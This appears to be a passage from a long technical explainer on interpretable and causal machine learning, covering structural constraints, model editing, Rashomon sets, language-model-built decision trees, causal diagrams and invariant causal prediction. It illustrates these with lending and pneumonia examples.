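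Designers can also avoid some of the ambiguity by letting each input reach the outcome by only one route. If the second rule used missed payments instead of heavy debt, the contributions of debt, rent and missed payments would together determine every weight, as long as the three inputs varied separately in the records and strained budget had some influence on default. Confounders could still distort those weights, however, and the restriction rules out networks in which a fact actually affects the outcome in two ways, as heavy debt does here. In those cases, a lender that wants to cite a strained budget in its letters needs independent assessments of applicants' budgets, because repayment records cannot show whether the label is true.

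## Limits on inputs, directions and shapes

To draw a rule-fact network, experts must specify which facts influence which others. A lender who doesn't know all of this may still be sure that application numbers are irrelevant, or that more debt should never make an applicant look safer. Developers can build this kind of knowledge into a model with a structural constraint, which limits the inputs, directions or shapes the model may use.

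### Leaving out an input

The simplest constraint is to leave an input out. If a is the excluded input and x stands for all the others, the model f must satisfy

f(x, a) = f(x, a′)

for any two values a and a′, so changing a alone never changes the score.

A model can still get some of the information in an excluded input from a permitted input, called a proxy. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers, half from group A and half from group B, and leaves group membership out of its model because the law forbids using it. Most of group A lives in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. In both areas, 10 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B defaulted.

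| District | Group A | Group B | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 of 400 defaulted | 20 of 100 defaulted | 12% |
| South | 10 of 100 defaulted | 80 of 400 defaulted | 18% |

A model that receives only the district estimates the risk of default at 12 percent in one district and 18 percent in the other, although moving between them would not change anyone's risk. If the lender refuses everyone with an estimated risk above 15 percent, it refuses 80 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A, and truthfully gives the district as the reason in its letters.

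The lender can avoid this by including the group during training. An additive model then assigns the whole difference of 10 percentage points to the group and nothing to the district. When the lender replaces the group's term with its average, everyone gets 15 percent. Caruana recommends keeping the troublesome inputs, letting the model become as biased as it can, and then deleting or editing what it has learned. The reason, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld, 2018), is that learning algorithms extract as much signal as possible from the inputs they have and so model the missing ones indirectly. The lender can only use this method if it has recorded each borrower's group.

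Leaving out an input can also worsen predictions more for some groups than for others. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained an additive model on American census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Removing sex from the inputs raised the prediction error by 5.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men. Men outnumber women two to one in these records, which may be why the error rose less for men.

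### Forcing a direction

Monotonicity requires the score to move in only one direction as an input rises. For a rising score, take two cases x and x′ that are identical except that input i is higher in x′. The model must satisfy

f(x) ≤ f(x′)

In an additive model, this means the curve for input i never falls. Straub's rules meet the condition for every fact because no weight can be negative.

Developers can impose the condition during training, for example by having a tree-building algorithm skip any split that would move the score the wrong way. They can also train without it and correct the curve afterwards with isotonic regression. That method finds the rising curve closest to the learned one, giving more weight to the parts that cover more people.

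Suppose the lender's model adds 2 points for debt payments of 20 to 30 percent of income, 5 points for 30 to 40 percent, and 3 points for 40 to 50 percent. The three ranges contain 300, 100 and 300 borrowers. The drop from 5 to 3 breaks the rule, so the method replaces both values with their weighted average, (5 × 100 + 3 × 300) / 400 = 3.5.

A monotonicity constraint rules out a wrong direction, but it doesn't determine the size of the effect. In the invented pneumonia figures, 10 percent of patients without asthma die under usual care. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and the developer requires that asthma never lower the predicted risk.

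| Asthmatic patients in intensive care | Their death rate in the records | Their predicted risk under the constraint | Their risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Half | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the constrained model can do no better than predict the same 9.5 percent risk for everybody. The direction is no longer wrong, but the prediction is less than half the risk at home. In the second row, the relationship in the records already has the right direction, so the constraint has no effect and the prediction is still 7.5 points too low. Likewise, the lender's network that gave missed payments a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.2 was already monotone, so the constraint would not have corrected the weight.

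A forbidden effect can also return through a correlated input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, 80 of them use an inhaler, and nobody else does. An unconstrained model adds −0.2 to the score for asthma and 0 for inhaler use. If the developer forbids asthma from lowering the score, training sets the asthma term to 0 and the inhaler term to about −0.196. Most patients with asthma then get almost the same reduction as before, though the asthma term looks harmless.

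In the online discussion *Monotone models*, Garve asked the developers of InterpretML, a software library for additive models, to add monotonicity constraints. Caruana, who works on the library, warned that if a model has two copies of an input and only one is constrained, it can use the other to undo the constraint, and that all learning methods have this problem. One participant from a regulated industry needed every input to be monotone, and Caruana agreed that constraints during training are the best choice in that case. Constraining every input would also stop the model in the pneumonia example from undoing the constraint, because the inhaler could not lower the score either.

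The library now offers both methods. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* recommends correcting the curves after training, so that correlated inputs cannot compensate. However, this can leave part of an effect in place. When Garve duplicated a column in artificial data, the model split the effect evenly between the two copies, so correcting only one would have removed only half of the effect.

### Forbidding interactions

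In an additive model without pairwise terms, changing one input has the same effect on the score whatever the other inputs are. For any two values a and b of an input, and any two sets of values c and d for the rest,

f(a, c) − f(b, c) = f(a, d) − f(b, d)

An additive model cannot contain a rule in which one input matters only in combination with another. The 46 findings in the pneumonia records form 1,035 pairs, and some of those pairs would probably seem important by chance. But an additive model can still learn any non-causal relationship that involves a single input, including the asthma pattern.

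It also excludes real interactions. Suppose a hospital does record treatment, and its patients fall into four groups of equal size with these death rates:

| | Usual care | Intensive care | Real benefit | Benefit in an additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 8.5 points |
| No asthma | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 8.5 points |

A model that adds up percentage points can assign intensive care only one effect, so it learns the average of the two benefits. A doctor with one intensive care bed left would see no reason in the model to give it to the patient with asthma.

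Developers can allow a few pairwise terms, but someone has to interpret each one. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia records has a term for age and cancer that assigns younger cancer patients a higher risk than older ones. Weld suggests that people who develop cancer young are probably critically ill. A pairwise term can also break monotonicity, even if the separate curve for each input only rises.

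### Fewer rules, and rules in order of risk

Developers can also cap the size of a model:

number of rules in f ≤ k

The same limit can apply to the number of leaves in a tree or terms in an additive model. It prevents a model from using a long list of weak coincidences, but the strongest association usually remains, whether or not it is causal. For example, when the lender's model was limited to one test, it used collection calls.

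When a model relies on few inputs, it can also be harder to see where an effect comes from. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of one algorithm on the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. One version cycles through all the inputs in turn, while the other always works on whichever input reduces the error most and so relies on fewer of them. Their overall prediction errors differed by only half a percent, but the first version showed a clear effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, and the second showed almost none. Chang and colleagues warn that the second kind of model can pick up racial bias through stronger inputs that are correlated with race. An auditor who looked only at the curve for race could therefore miss this bias and approve the model.

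A falling rule list puts its rules in order of risk, so that the first rules catch the people in most danger. If p₁ is the share of people matched by the first rule who had the bad outcome, p₂ the share for the second, and so on, the condition is

p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₘ

Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, extend the idea to decision trees. Wherever one branch of a split ends and the other continues, the risk at the end point must be at least as high as any risk further along the other branch. They tested such trees on 21 data sets. On one set of reoffending records, the falling trees had an error rate of 30.5 percent, against 30.4 percent for trees without the constraint, but missed fewer of the people who reoffended (12.6 percent against 15.4). The error rate rose more on other data sets, including a medical one where it went from 3.1 to 6.1 percent.

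The falling condition saves time in an emergency, but it restricts only the order of the risks. The following invented list satisfies it:

1. If blood pressure is very low, the risk of death is 40 percent.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 65 and does not have asthma, the risk is 15 percent.
3. Otherwise, the risk is 5 percent.

A 70-year-old with asthma and normal blood pressure falls into the lowest-risk group. The list ranks patients correctly by their risk under current care, but that ranking is wrong for deciding who can go home.

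### Editing a model after training

In a generalized additive model (GAM), a person can change one curve without changing the others. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents software that lets doctors do this without writing code. In its example, a hypothetical doctor opens a model trained on the Pittsburgh pneumonia records and finds that asthma has a score of −0.2, where 0 is the average. The doctor selects the score and clicks "delete", which raises it to 0.

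The scores are logarithms of odds, so this edit multiplies an asthmatic patient's predicted odds of dying by e^0.2, or about 1.22. A risk of 10 percent becomes about 12 percent. The software immediately shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, either for all patients or only for those the edit affects. It also shows how the affected patients differ from the rest, and it keeps a history where the doctor can record the reason for the edit or undo it.

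In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) report using the software on the pneumonia model with a physician. They made the same edit to asthma and called it conservative, because it gives asthmatic patients an average risk when their risk should arguably be above average. They wanted further experiments before raising the predicted risk any more. In the invented example, removing the effect of asthma would raise the predicted risk from 5 percent to about 10 percent, still short of the 20 percent risk at home.

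The group also edited the curve for age, which dropped after 100. They gave the oldest patients the same risk as slightly younger ones, which affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000. The model then misclassified two survivors it had previously classified correctly, so accuracy fell by 0.0004. The software also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who tend to live longer.

A display like this can show an edit's side effects, but it can't confirm that the edit is right, because it compares predictions with outcomes at hospitals that sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. If a doctor raised the asthma score to match the risk these patients would face at home, the model would look less accurate on those hospitals' records.

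Whether an edit is cautious also depends on the decision. In a second project, on sepsis in children, the physician kept high risk scores for some extreme blood pressure readings that were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm was safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that they might lower the predicted risk instead in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. A lender that raises risk scores to be safe will refuse more people.

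Experts may also disagree about what a curve should look like. Seven data scientists tried the software on a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0 to 3 percent of income, levelled off, and fell from 8 percent onwards. Five of them thought the initial rise made sense because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed it anyway, one to make the curve monotone and the other to avoid punishing people without debt. Another kept it, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. All seven enjoyed using the software, but one worried that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want".

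Retraining can undo an edit. If the hospital drops asthma from the inputs and retrains the model, the effect shifts to the inhaler, with a score of about −0.196, as it did under the monotonicity constraint. It is safer to keep asthma among the inputs and repeat the edit after each training.

Weld suggests another remedy, which is to add an input for the missing information, such as whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. The retrained model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This works only if the records include enough asthmatic patients who had not seen a specialist.

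### Choosing among equally accurate models

Sometimes nobody needs to edit the model, because another one is about as accurate and makes more sense. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible:

loss(f) ≤ (1 + ε) × loss(best model)

Here ε is a small tolerance, such as 0.01 for 1 percent. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

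According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), noise in the world creates these large sets of good models, which often include simple ones. Babbar and colleagues found an average of about 1,250 near-best falling trees on the COMPAS reoffending records, but only one on the census income records. An expert who dislikes the best tree may therefore have many alternatives or none, depending on the dataset.

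Finding and comparing all these models takes special software. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that recovers almost all of the near-best decision trees with far less time and memory than earlier methods. *VAR* (2025) describes tools for exploring the results, such as TimberTrek, which displays a whole set of trees in one diagram. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) notes that sets of near-best models are still hard to compute for most other kinds of model.

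A highly predictive non-causal input can keep the sensible models out of the set. In the lender's records, a test on collection calls made 10 mistakes and a test on debt made 80. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the set contains only models with at most 10.5 mistakes, so the lender probably won't find one that doesn't use the calls. The lender has to exclude the calls first and then compute the set from the remaining inputs.

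Equally accurate models can also differ in their causal properties, according to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025). This is a good reason to search among them, but experts can choose only by what the models show. On the Florida records, Chang and colleagues found three additive models with similar accuracy, one of which showed no effect of race while another showed a strong effect. A lender or court that picked the first because it looked fair might have picked a model that hid the effect in other inputs.

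### Trees built by language models

Editing curves and searching sets of models take a lot of expert time. Another approach is to state the constraints in ordinary language and have a language model build the tree. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 tools for viewing, pruning and replacing parts of a decision tree. The language model receives the data and a short description of the inputs, then writes code and checks the results for up to 20 rounds. Building each tree takes at most ten minutes and costs no more than $0.30. The finished tree runs without the language model, and people can read the tree and the notes from its construction.

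These trees predicted better than trees from a carefully tuned standard algorithm on 16 of 17 data sets, each with at most 2,500 cases. Opaque models were still more accurate on most of the data sets.

To test monotonicity, Yakushev and colleagues listed the inputs that should raise or lower the prediction and asked GPT-5 to respect those directions. They then varied each input for 100 test cases and calculated

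1 − 2v

where v is the share of cases in which the prediction ever moved the wrong way, so a tree with no such case scores 1. The trees scored 1.00 on three data sets, including one on loan defaults, and 0.99 on a fourth. The last figure means that about one case in 200 broke the rule. Trees from the standard algorithm, which had no such constraint, scored between 0.00 and 0.83.

Prompting a language model to make a tree monotone doesn't guarantee that it will, but a developer can check this constraint exactly. A program can compare every pair of end points that differ only because of the input in question, and either prove that the tree is monotone or find an exception. This is a better test than sampling 100 cases, and it doesn't depend on what the language model says about its own work.

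Fairness is harder to check because it can mean several things. For the census income data, Yakushev and colleagues asked for a tree that was as gender-neutral as possible, even if that made it less accurate. The construction notes list marital status, occupation and working hours as possible proxies for sex and include a proposal to remove them. Another proposal was to raise the predictions at end points where at least 60 percent of people are women, which would use information about sex without making it an input. The resulting tree had smaller gaps between men and women and was somewhat less accurate.

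A similar request on school performance data reduced five of seven measures of the gender gap and increased the other two. The largest difference between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate fell from 9.9 to 6.9 percent. But when the researchers also compared groups by their parents' education, which the prompt had not mentioned, the largest difference rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent, an increase that checking gender alone would have missed.

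A language model can also supply knowledge that the records lack. Yakushev and colleagues removed blood glucose from a set of diabetes records and told GPT-5 only that it was very important and would be available later. The resulting tree did about as well as one built with the glucose data. A hospital might use the same method to add intensive care to a pneumonia model. However, a hospital that never recorded treatment could not check the resulting rule, whereas the researchers could check theirs because they had kept the glucose data.

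The descriptions also affect a tree's error, and even correct background knowledge can increase it. On a data set about aircraft noise, the average error was 3.62 with the correct description, 3.23 with none and 3.85 with a description of something else.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, give the language model even more control. It writes simple rules from the names of the inputs and gives each a confidence rating from 1 to 10. An ordinary algorithm arranges the rules into a tree using a few labelled cases, starting with the highest-rated rules. The language model then reviews each path and can replace the answer at its end if its confidence in a different answer is high enough.

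This could correct the asthma pattern if the language model gives more weight to medical knowledge than to a few hospital records. It could equally replace a correct answer with a common misconception. The confidence ratings can't show which has happened, because they come from the same language model that wrote the rules. A doctor or loan officer who reviews the tree should therefore see which answers the language model changed and what the records showed before the change.

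## Causal diagrams and tests of stability across settings

Limits on inputs and shapes need little causal knowledge. Developers who know enough to draw a causal diagram can also train each part of a model only on the causal parents in the diagram. Those with records from several settings, such as different branches, hospitals or years, can keep only the rules whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.

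### Training each part on its causal parents

In the lender's diagram, job loss and debt burden are the causal parents of default, and job loss is the only parent of debt burden. The lender therefore trains a default model on job loss and debt burden, and a debt model on job loss alone. The lender cannot use collection calls in the default model because no arrow runs from the calls to default.

The lender can use the models together to answer "what if" questions. To estimate how many borrowers would default if nobody spent more than 20 percent of income on debt, the lender caps debt burden at 20 percent and runs the default model. To estimate the effect of a factory closure, it changes job loss, uses the debt model to predict the new debt burdens, and enters both in the default model. Changing only job loss in an ordinary model would leave debt at its old level and underestimate the effect.

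*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) tested this approach on data from an imaginary factory. Each record describes a production batch by its size, the properties of the material, the number of workers ("personnel"), a productivity index and the energy consumed. Equations with random noise generated 8,000 batches for training and 8,000 for testing. Only batch size and productivity affect energy directly. But batch size also influences personnel, and this confounding makes personnel a good predictor of energy, even though adding workers would not change how much energy a batch uses.

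Zapata Gonzalez trained six kinds of model twice, once on all the other variables and once according to the diagram. Three are readable: linear regression, additive models, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Without the diagram, the models relied heavily on personnel. The formula from symbolic regression contained productivity and personnel but not batch size.

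The models then had to predict what energy use would be if every batch had 300 units. The correct answers came from the equations that generated the data. The table gives each model's total error as a percentage of total energy.

| Model | Test batches, all inputs | Test batches, diagram | What if, all inputs | What if, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression | 0.75% | 0.14% | 42.35% | 0.34% |
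| Additive model | 0.22% | 0.15% | 10.22% | 0.41% |
| Linear regression | 0.74% | 9.50% | 41.47% | 6.19% |
| Random forest | 7.81% | 7.64% | 8.66% | 0.68% |
| Boosted trees | 3.43% | 3.55% | 11.50% | 0.74% |
| Neural network | 2.01% | 12.64% | 42.26% | 0.60% |

Training with the diagram was not clearly better or worse than training without it on the test batches. A developer who chose a linear regression by its test error would have kept personnel as an input, because the error was 0.74 percent with it and 9.50 percent without it. On the what-if question, the worst model trained with the diagram did better than the best one trained without it. The readable models trained with the diagram also represented the factory more accurately. Symbolic regression recovered nearly all the terms of the generating equations with the diagram, but none when it could use every input.

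Part of the gap arises because Zapata Gonzalez changed only batch size, to 300, for the ordinary models and left personnel and productivity at their old values. The formula from symbolic regression did not include batch size, so its predictions did not change. It might have done much better with the new numbers of workers. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of choosing the right inputs from the benefit of carrying a change through the diagram.

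The benefit was smaller on four benchmark data sets with 4 to 9 variables each. For most kinds of model, the diagram changed the error on test cases by less than one percentage point. It lowered the what-if error by 6 to 9 points, for example from 112.3 to 104.7 percent for additive models. These predictions are still poor, since always predicting zero on the normalised scale of these data would give an error of 100 percent.

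Zapata Gonzalez took the factory's diagram from the equations that generated the data, so it was certain to be correct. The benchmark data sets also came with their true diagrams, and Zapata Gonzalez acknowledges that the study did not test wrong ones. In practice, developers get a diagram from experts, from algorithms that infer one from data, or from both, and nobody can confirm that it is exactly right. Zapata Gonzalez still recommends using one, because a diagram states assumptions that developers would otherwise leave unstated.

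Even with a correct diagram, the weight on debt is still confounded if the lender never asked about job loss.

### When the diagram is wrong

An arrow that points the wrong way in a causal diagram can reverse the conclusion, and the error may not be detectable from the data. *Use What You Know* (2026) describes a model that estimates causal effects and accepts part of a diagram as input. In one test, the data fitted "treatment influences outcome" and "outcome influences treatment" equally well. With the correct arrow, the model estimated the effect correctly. With the arrow reversed, it concluded that changing the treatment does nothing to the outcome, which would be true if the reversed diagram were correct.

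With more variables, the mistake sometimes shows up in the data. Suppose the lender's expert draws the arrow from collection calls to default instead of from default to calls. The diagram then implies that calls and debt are unrelated, because their only connection is a shared effect, default. In the records, borrowers with heavy debt receive more calls, so the diagram must be wrong.

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) proposes a general test for causal diagrams. A diagram implies that each variable is independent of everything it does not influence, once its direct causes are known. The test measures how often the data violate these independences, then does the same for many copies of the diagram with the variables' names shuffled. An expert's diagram passes if it has clearly fewer violations than the shuffled copies. On several real data sets, diagrams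 that experts had agreed on passed even though the data violated a high share of the independences. The test can therefore detect a diagram that is no better than guesswork, but passing it is weak evidence for any particular arrow.

Mistakes can also build up along a chain. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) considers an analyst who wants to know how salt affects length of life and fits the chain

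salt → marker → length of life

to data in which salt and length of life are uncorrelated. Suppose the marker, which could be something in the blood, has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. The chain then implies a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5 between salt and length of life, when the true figure is 0. That is the maximum for a chain with one marker. With nine markers the implied correlation can reach 0.88, and with enough of them it can come as close to 1 as the analyst likes. Anyone who trains each link separately should therefore also compare the two ends of the chain directly.

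Some mistakes in a causal diagram do little harm. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated traffic signals, cars and pedestrians, in which researchers trained models on the true diagram and on several wrong ones. Leaving out one effect of the signals on pedestrians hardly changed the accuracy. The researchers concluded that the harm depends heavily on the diagram, the question and the type of mistake, so a lender cannot assume that a nearly correct diagram gives nearly correct answers.

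The term "causal feature selection" can also mislead. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) defines it as finding the outcome's Markov blanket, which is the set of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these variables are known, no others improve the prediction. For the lender, the Markov blanket of default includes collection calls, so software that selects "causal features" in this sense would keep the input that the diagram was meant to exclude.

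### Invariant causal prediction

When nobody can draw a reliable diagram, comparing different settings can partly replace it. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use the fact that a cause keeps its relation to the outcome when other things change. If a set of inputs contains all the direct causes, the distribution of the outcome given those inputs should be the same in every setting, provided nothing else that directly affects the outcome differs between settings. This property is called invariance.

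Suppose the lender has two branches with 1,000 borrowers each, and debt is the only cause of default. Half the borrowers at branch A have heavy debt, compared with a fifth at branch B. Branch A's collection agency calls only people who have defaulted, while branch B's also calls people who are late on payments.

| Borrowers | Default rate at A | Default rate at B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.5% | 8% |
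| With heavy debt | 20% | 20% |
| Without heavy debt | 5% | 5% |
| Who received calls | 100% | 50% |

Invariant causal prediction tests every set of inputs. The empty set fails because default rates differ between branches. Debt alone passes, but calls fail, both alone and together with debt. The method reports the inputs that appear in every set that passed, here only debt. If the records also contained the last digit of the application number, debt and the digit together would pass. The method would still not report the digit, because debt passes without it.

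If S* is the set of true causes, Ŝ is the set that the method reports, and α is the false-alarm rate of the test (usually 0.05), Peters and colleagues prove that

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short. S* is one of the sets the method tests, and a valid test wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Whenever S* passes, the method cannot report an input outside it, because it reports only inputs that are in every passing set.

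The lender doesn't need to know why the branches differ. But if branch B records a default after 60 days without payment and branch A after 90, the setting acts on the outcome directly, and even the true causes will fail the stability test. A lender with one branch can create settings by splitting its records on something that default cannot influence, such as the year of application. It must not split them by whether the agency called, because default can influence that.

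The guarantee covers only false claims, so a method that never reported anything would also satisfy it. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out that the theorem does not cover power, the chance of detecting a set that is not invariant. Power depends on the settings, the number of cases and the test. With only one setting there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method reports nothing.

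Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out which sets are invariant when the settings differ enough. They are exactly the sets that contain every causal parent and no effect of the outcome, direct or indirect. This result needs two conditions, and either can fail without the other:

- The settings must differ in the causes. If both branches had the same share of borrowers with heavy debt, their overall default rates would be equal. The empty set would pass, and the method would report nothing.
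- The settings must differ in how the effects arise. If both agencies worked the same way, a call would mean the same thing at both branches for borrowers with the same debt. Debt and calls together would then pass.

In the second case, invariant causal prediction would still report only debt, because debt also passes the invariance test by itself. But a developer who looked for the most accurate invariant set would choose the set that includes the calls.

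### A rule learner that tests every leaf

Testing every set soon becomes impossible as inputs are added. Ten inputs form 1,024 sets, and the 46 findings in the pneumonia records form about 70 trillion. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by assuming that the outcome follows a conjunction, such as "heavy debt and no job". A journal published the method in 2026 as *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine*.

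An ordinary set covering machine builds a conjunction one condition at a time. It scores each candidate condition by

negatives excluded − p × positives excluded

where negatives are cases without the outcome, positives are cases with it, and p sets how heavily to penalise wrongly excluding a positive. The algorithm adds the condition with the highest score, sets aside the cases that fail it, and repeats the process on the rest. The result is a tree with a single branch. Each condition has a negative leaf for the cases that fail it, and the cases that pass every condition end up in one positive leaf. Nothing in the score distinguishes a cause from an effect.

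The invariant version adds three tests:

1. Before scoring a condition, the algorithm looks at the cases that would land in its negative leaf and compares their outcome rates across settings. If a chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.05, it discards the condition.
2. After adding the best remaining condition, it makes the same comparison among the cases that have passed every condition so far. If the test finds no difference, it stops. Otherwise it looks for another condition.
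3. At the end, it can prune the conjunction. It removes an input if the outcome is still independent of the setting given the remaining inputs.

The first test excludes conditions whose meaning changes between settings. The second keeps the algorithm running while a cause seems to be missing.

Godon and colleagues prove that if the outcome is independent of the setting in every leaf, the conjunction uses all the causal parents and none of the effects. It may also use irrelevant inputs, which is why the method includes pruning. The theorem assumes that:

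- the outcome is a conjunction of conditions on its causal parents, apart from random noise;
- the data include every causal parent, with no hidden confounders;
- the setting influences the inputs but does not act directly on the outcome;
- the independences in the data match those in the causal diagram, so that two real influences never cancel out exactly.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose people default only when they have both heavy debt and no job, but the conjunction contains only heavy debt. If more people lose their jobs in one town than in another, a larger share of heavily indebted borrowers will default there, so the outcome rates in that leaf will differ between the towns. Now suppose the conjunction contains collection calls. Who receives a call depends on both default and the agency's habits, so a call is stronger evidence of default where the agency calls only defaulters.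 The rates in some leaf will again differ. If no leaf shows a difference, neither mistake can be present.

The theorem does not guarantee that every genuine cause will pass. Suppose 10 percent of borrowers default when debt payments take 40 to 50 percent of their income, and 30 percent default when payments take more. A condition that splits borrowers at 40 percent puts both groups in the same leaf. If the higher-debt group makes up half of this leaf at bank branch A and three quarters at bank branch B, the leaf's default rates are 20 percent at A and 25 percent at B. With enough cases, the algorithm will discard the condition, even though debt causes default in the same way at both branches. Risk often rises gradually in lending and medicine, so assuming a conjunction could exclude many useful conditions.

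### Results in simulation and on real data

Godon and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data that met every assumption, with 10,000 cases in each of two settings. The outcome occurred when two causes were both present, but the simulation then flipped 5 percent of outcomes at random. In one setting, the first cause was present in 10 percent of cases and the second in 50 percent. In the other, the first was present in 50 percent and the second in 30 percent.

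The data also included a variable caused by the outcome. This variable copied the outcome in 95 percent of cases and otherwise took the number of the setting, 0 or 1. On average it disagreed with the outcome in about 2 percent of cases, while the correct rule, based on the two causes, was wrong in 5 percent. Any method that minimises errors should therefore predict from this variable rather than from the causes.

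| Method | Runs out of 100 that used only the causes |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 |
| Ordinary set covering machine | 0 |
| Invariant causal prediction, up to 5 irrelevant inputs | 96 to 99 |
| Invariant causal prediction, 6 irrelevant inputs | 9 |
| Invariant causal prediction, 7 irrelevant inputs | 0 |
| Invariant set covering machine, up to 7 irrelevant inputs | 96 to 99 |
| Invariant set covering machine, 10 to 200 irrelevant inputs | 86 to 96 |

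The version of invariant causal prediction in this comparison comes from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017). It began to miss causes, though the inputs it did report were still mostly right. Godon and colleagues suggest that it missed causes because its tests divide the cases by more and more inputs at once and so lose power. The new method's tests divide the cases only by the conditions chosen so far. Its running time rises in proportion to the number of inputs, while that of invariant causal prediction rises exponentially.

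The next experiment used six real data sets, where the assumptions probably do not hold. Other researchers had already listed which inputs cause the outcome in each one, for a study of 16 tasks that compared using only the causal inputs with using all of them. The algorithms could use up to ten conditions, and Godon and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data into training and test halves.

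| Outcome | What separates the two settings | Inputs (listed causes) | Error, ordinary | Error, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving food stamps | Region | 239 (137) | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| High income | Region | 232 (66) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Solving a school exercise | School | 26 (20) | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| College completion rate | Type of college | 118 (11) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | Hospital of first admission | 183 (37) | 0.38 | 0.46 |
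| Use of health care | Type of insurance | 3,595 (120) | 0.27 | 0.34 |

With ten conditions, the invariant method used more causal inputs than the ordinary one on four data sets and about the same number on a fifth. It also used more than a random choice of inputs would on four data sets, while the ordinary method did on two. This is encouraging, but random choice is a modest standard because, in the school data, nearly eight of ten randomly chosen inputs would be causes. Counting the causes in a conjunction also doesn't show whether its other inputs are harmless, because a single effect of the outcome can dominate a prediction.

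Godon and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. That is fair for food stamps but not for readmission, where an error of 0.46 is close to the 0.50 of a coin toss. A hospital would have little use for such a rule, even if it were stable. Because the training and test halves contained the same mix of settings, the errors show how much accuracy the constraint loses in familiar settings but not whether it helps in a new one.

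Part of the loss may come from the size of the data sets. Half of the income data covers about 832,000 people. With 400,000 people in each setting, a chi-squared test would reject a condition whose leaf had outcome rates of 10.0 and 10.2 percent in the two settings. Real relationships rarely match that closely, so a fixed significance threshold of 0.05 can exclude good causes because of differences too small to matter.

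A gentler approach is to penalise unstable rules instead of discarding them. Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Discriminant Patterns*, do this for ensembles, in which many rules contribute to each prediction. One penalty uses a causal diagram to favour stable inputs, and another favours rules that vary less. They report that their ensembles performed better under changed conditions than ordinary boosted ensembles. But a penalty only discourages the use of non-causal inputs, so training may still use one that predicts well enough.

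### Why passing a stability test does not show stability

The invariant set covering machine keeps a condition when its test finds no difference between settings. There may be no difference, or there may be too few data to detect one. The simulation's parameters show how the second can happen. The table gives the expected outcome rates, and the number of cases each is based on, for a conjunction that contains only the effect of the outcome.

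| | Setting 0 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate in the negative leaf | 0.5% | 0% |
| Cases with the outcome there, 10,000 per setting | 47 | 0 |
| Cases with the outcome there, 200 per setting | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome rate in the positive leaf | 100% | 82% |
| Cases with the outcome there, 200 per setting | 18 of 18 | 37 of 45 |

With 10,000 cases per setting, the counts of 47 and 0 clearly differ, and the algorithm discards the condition. With 200 cases per setting, the counts are 1 and 0, which no test could distinguish from chance. The condition passes and gets the highest score because it predicts so well. The algorithm then tests the positive leaf by comparing 18 of 18 with 37 of 45. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.056, just above the threshold, so training stops. The finished rule relies entirely on an effect of the outcome, yet it has passed both stability tests.

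Pruning would not help here. Without the effect, the outcome rates in the two settings are 9.5 and 18.5 percent, a difference large enough to detect even with 200 cases in each. The algorithm would keep the effect because it seems to explain this difference.

Invariant causal prediction tends to fail more safely than the set covering machine in small samples. If the effect passes by itself and the two causes pass together, the two sets share no input, so the method returns nothing and the lender learns that its data are inadequate. The set covering machine gives the lender a clear rule, which the lender may believe the tests have confirmed.

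Patel measured how often tests make such mistakes. In one simulation with 2,000 cases and ten inputs, the test that Patel adopted detected a missing cause every time. But when the set contained all the causes plus one effect of the outcome, it detected the problem in only 28 percent of trials. Two other designs rejected the true causes too often. The intended rate was 5 percent, but one rejected them in about half the trials and the other in nearly all. Large differences between settings help to reveal unstable relationships, but they also make some tests more error-prone because they leave few comparable cases in both settings.

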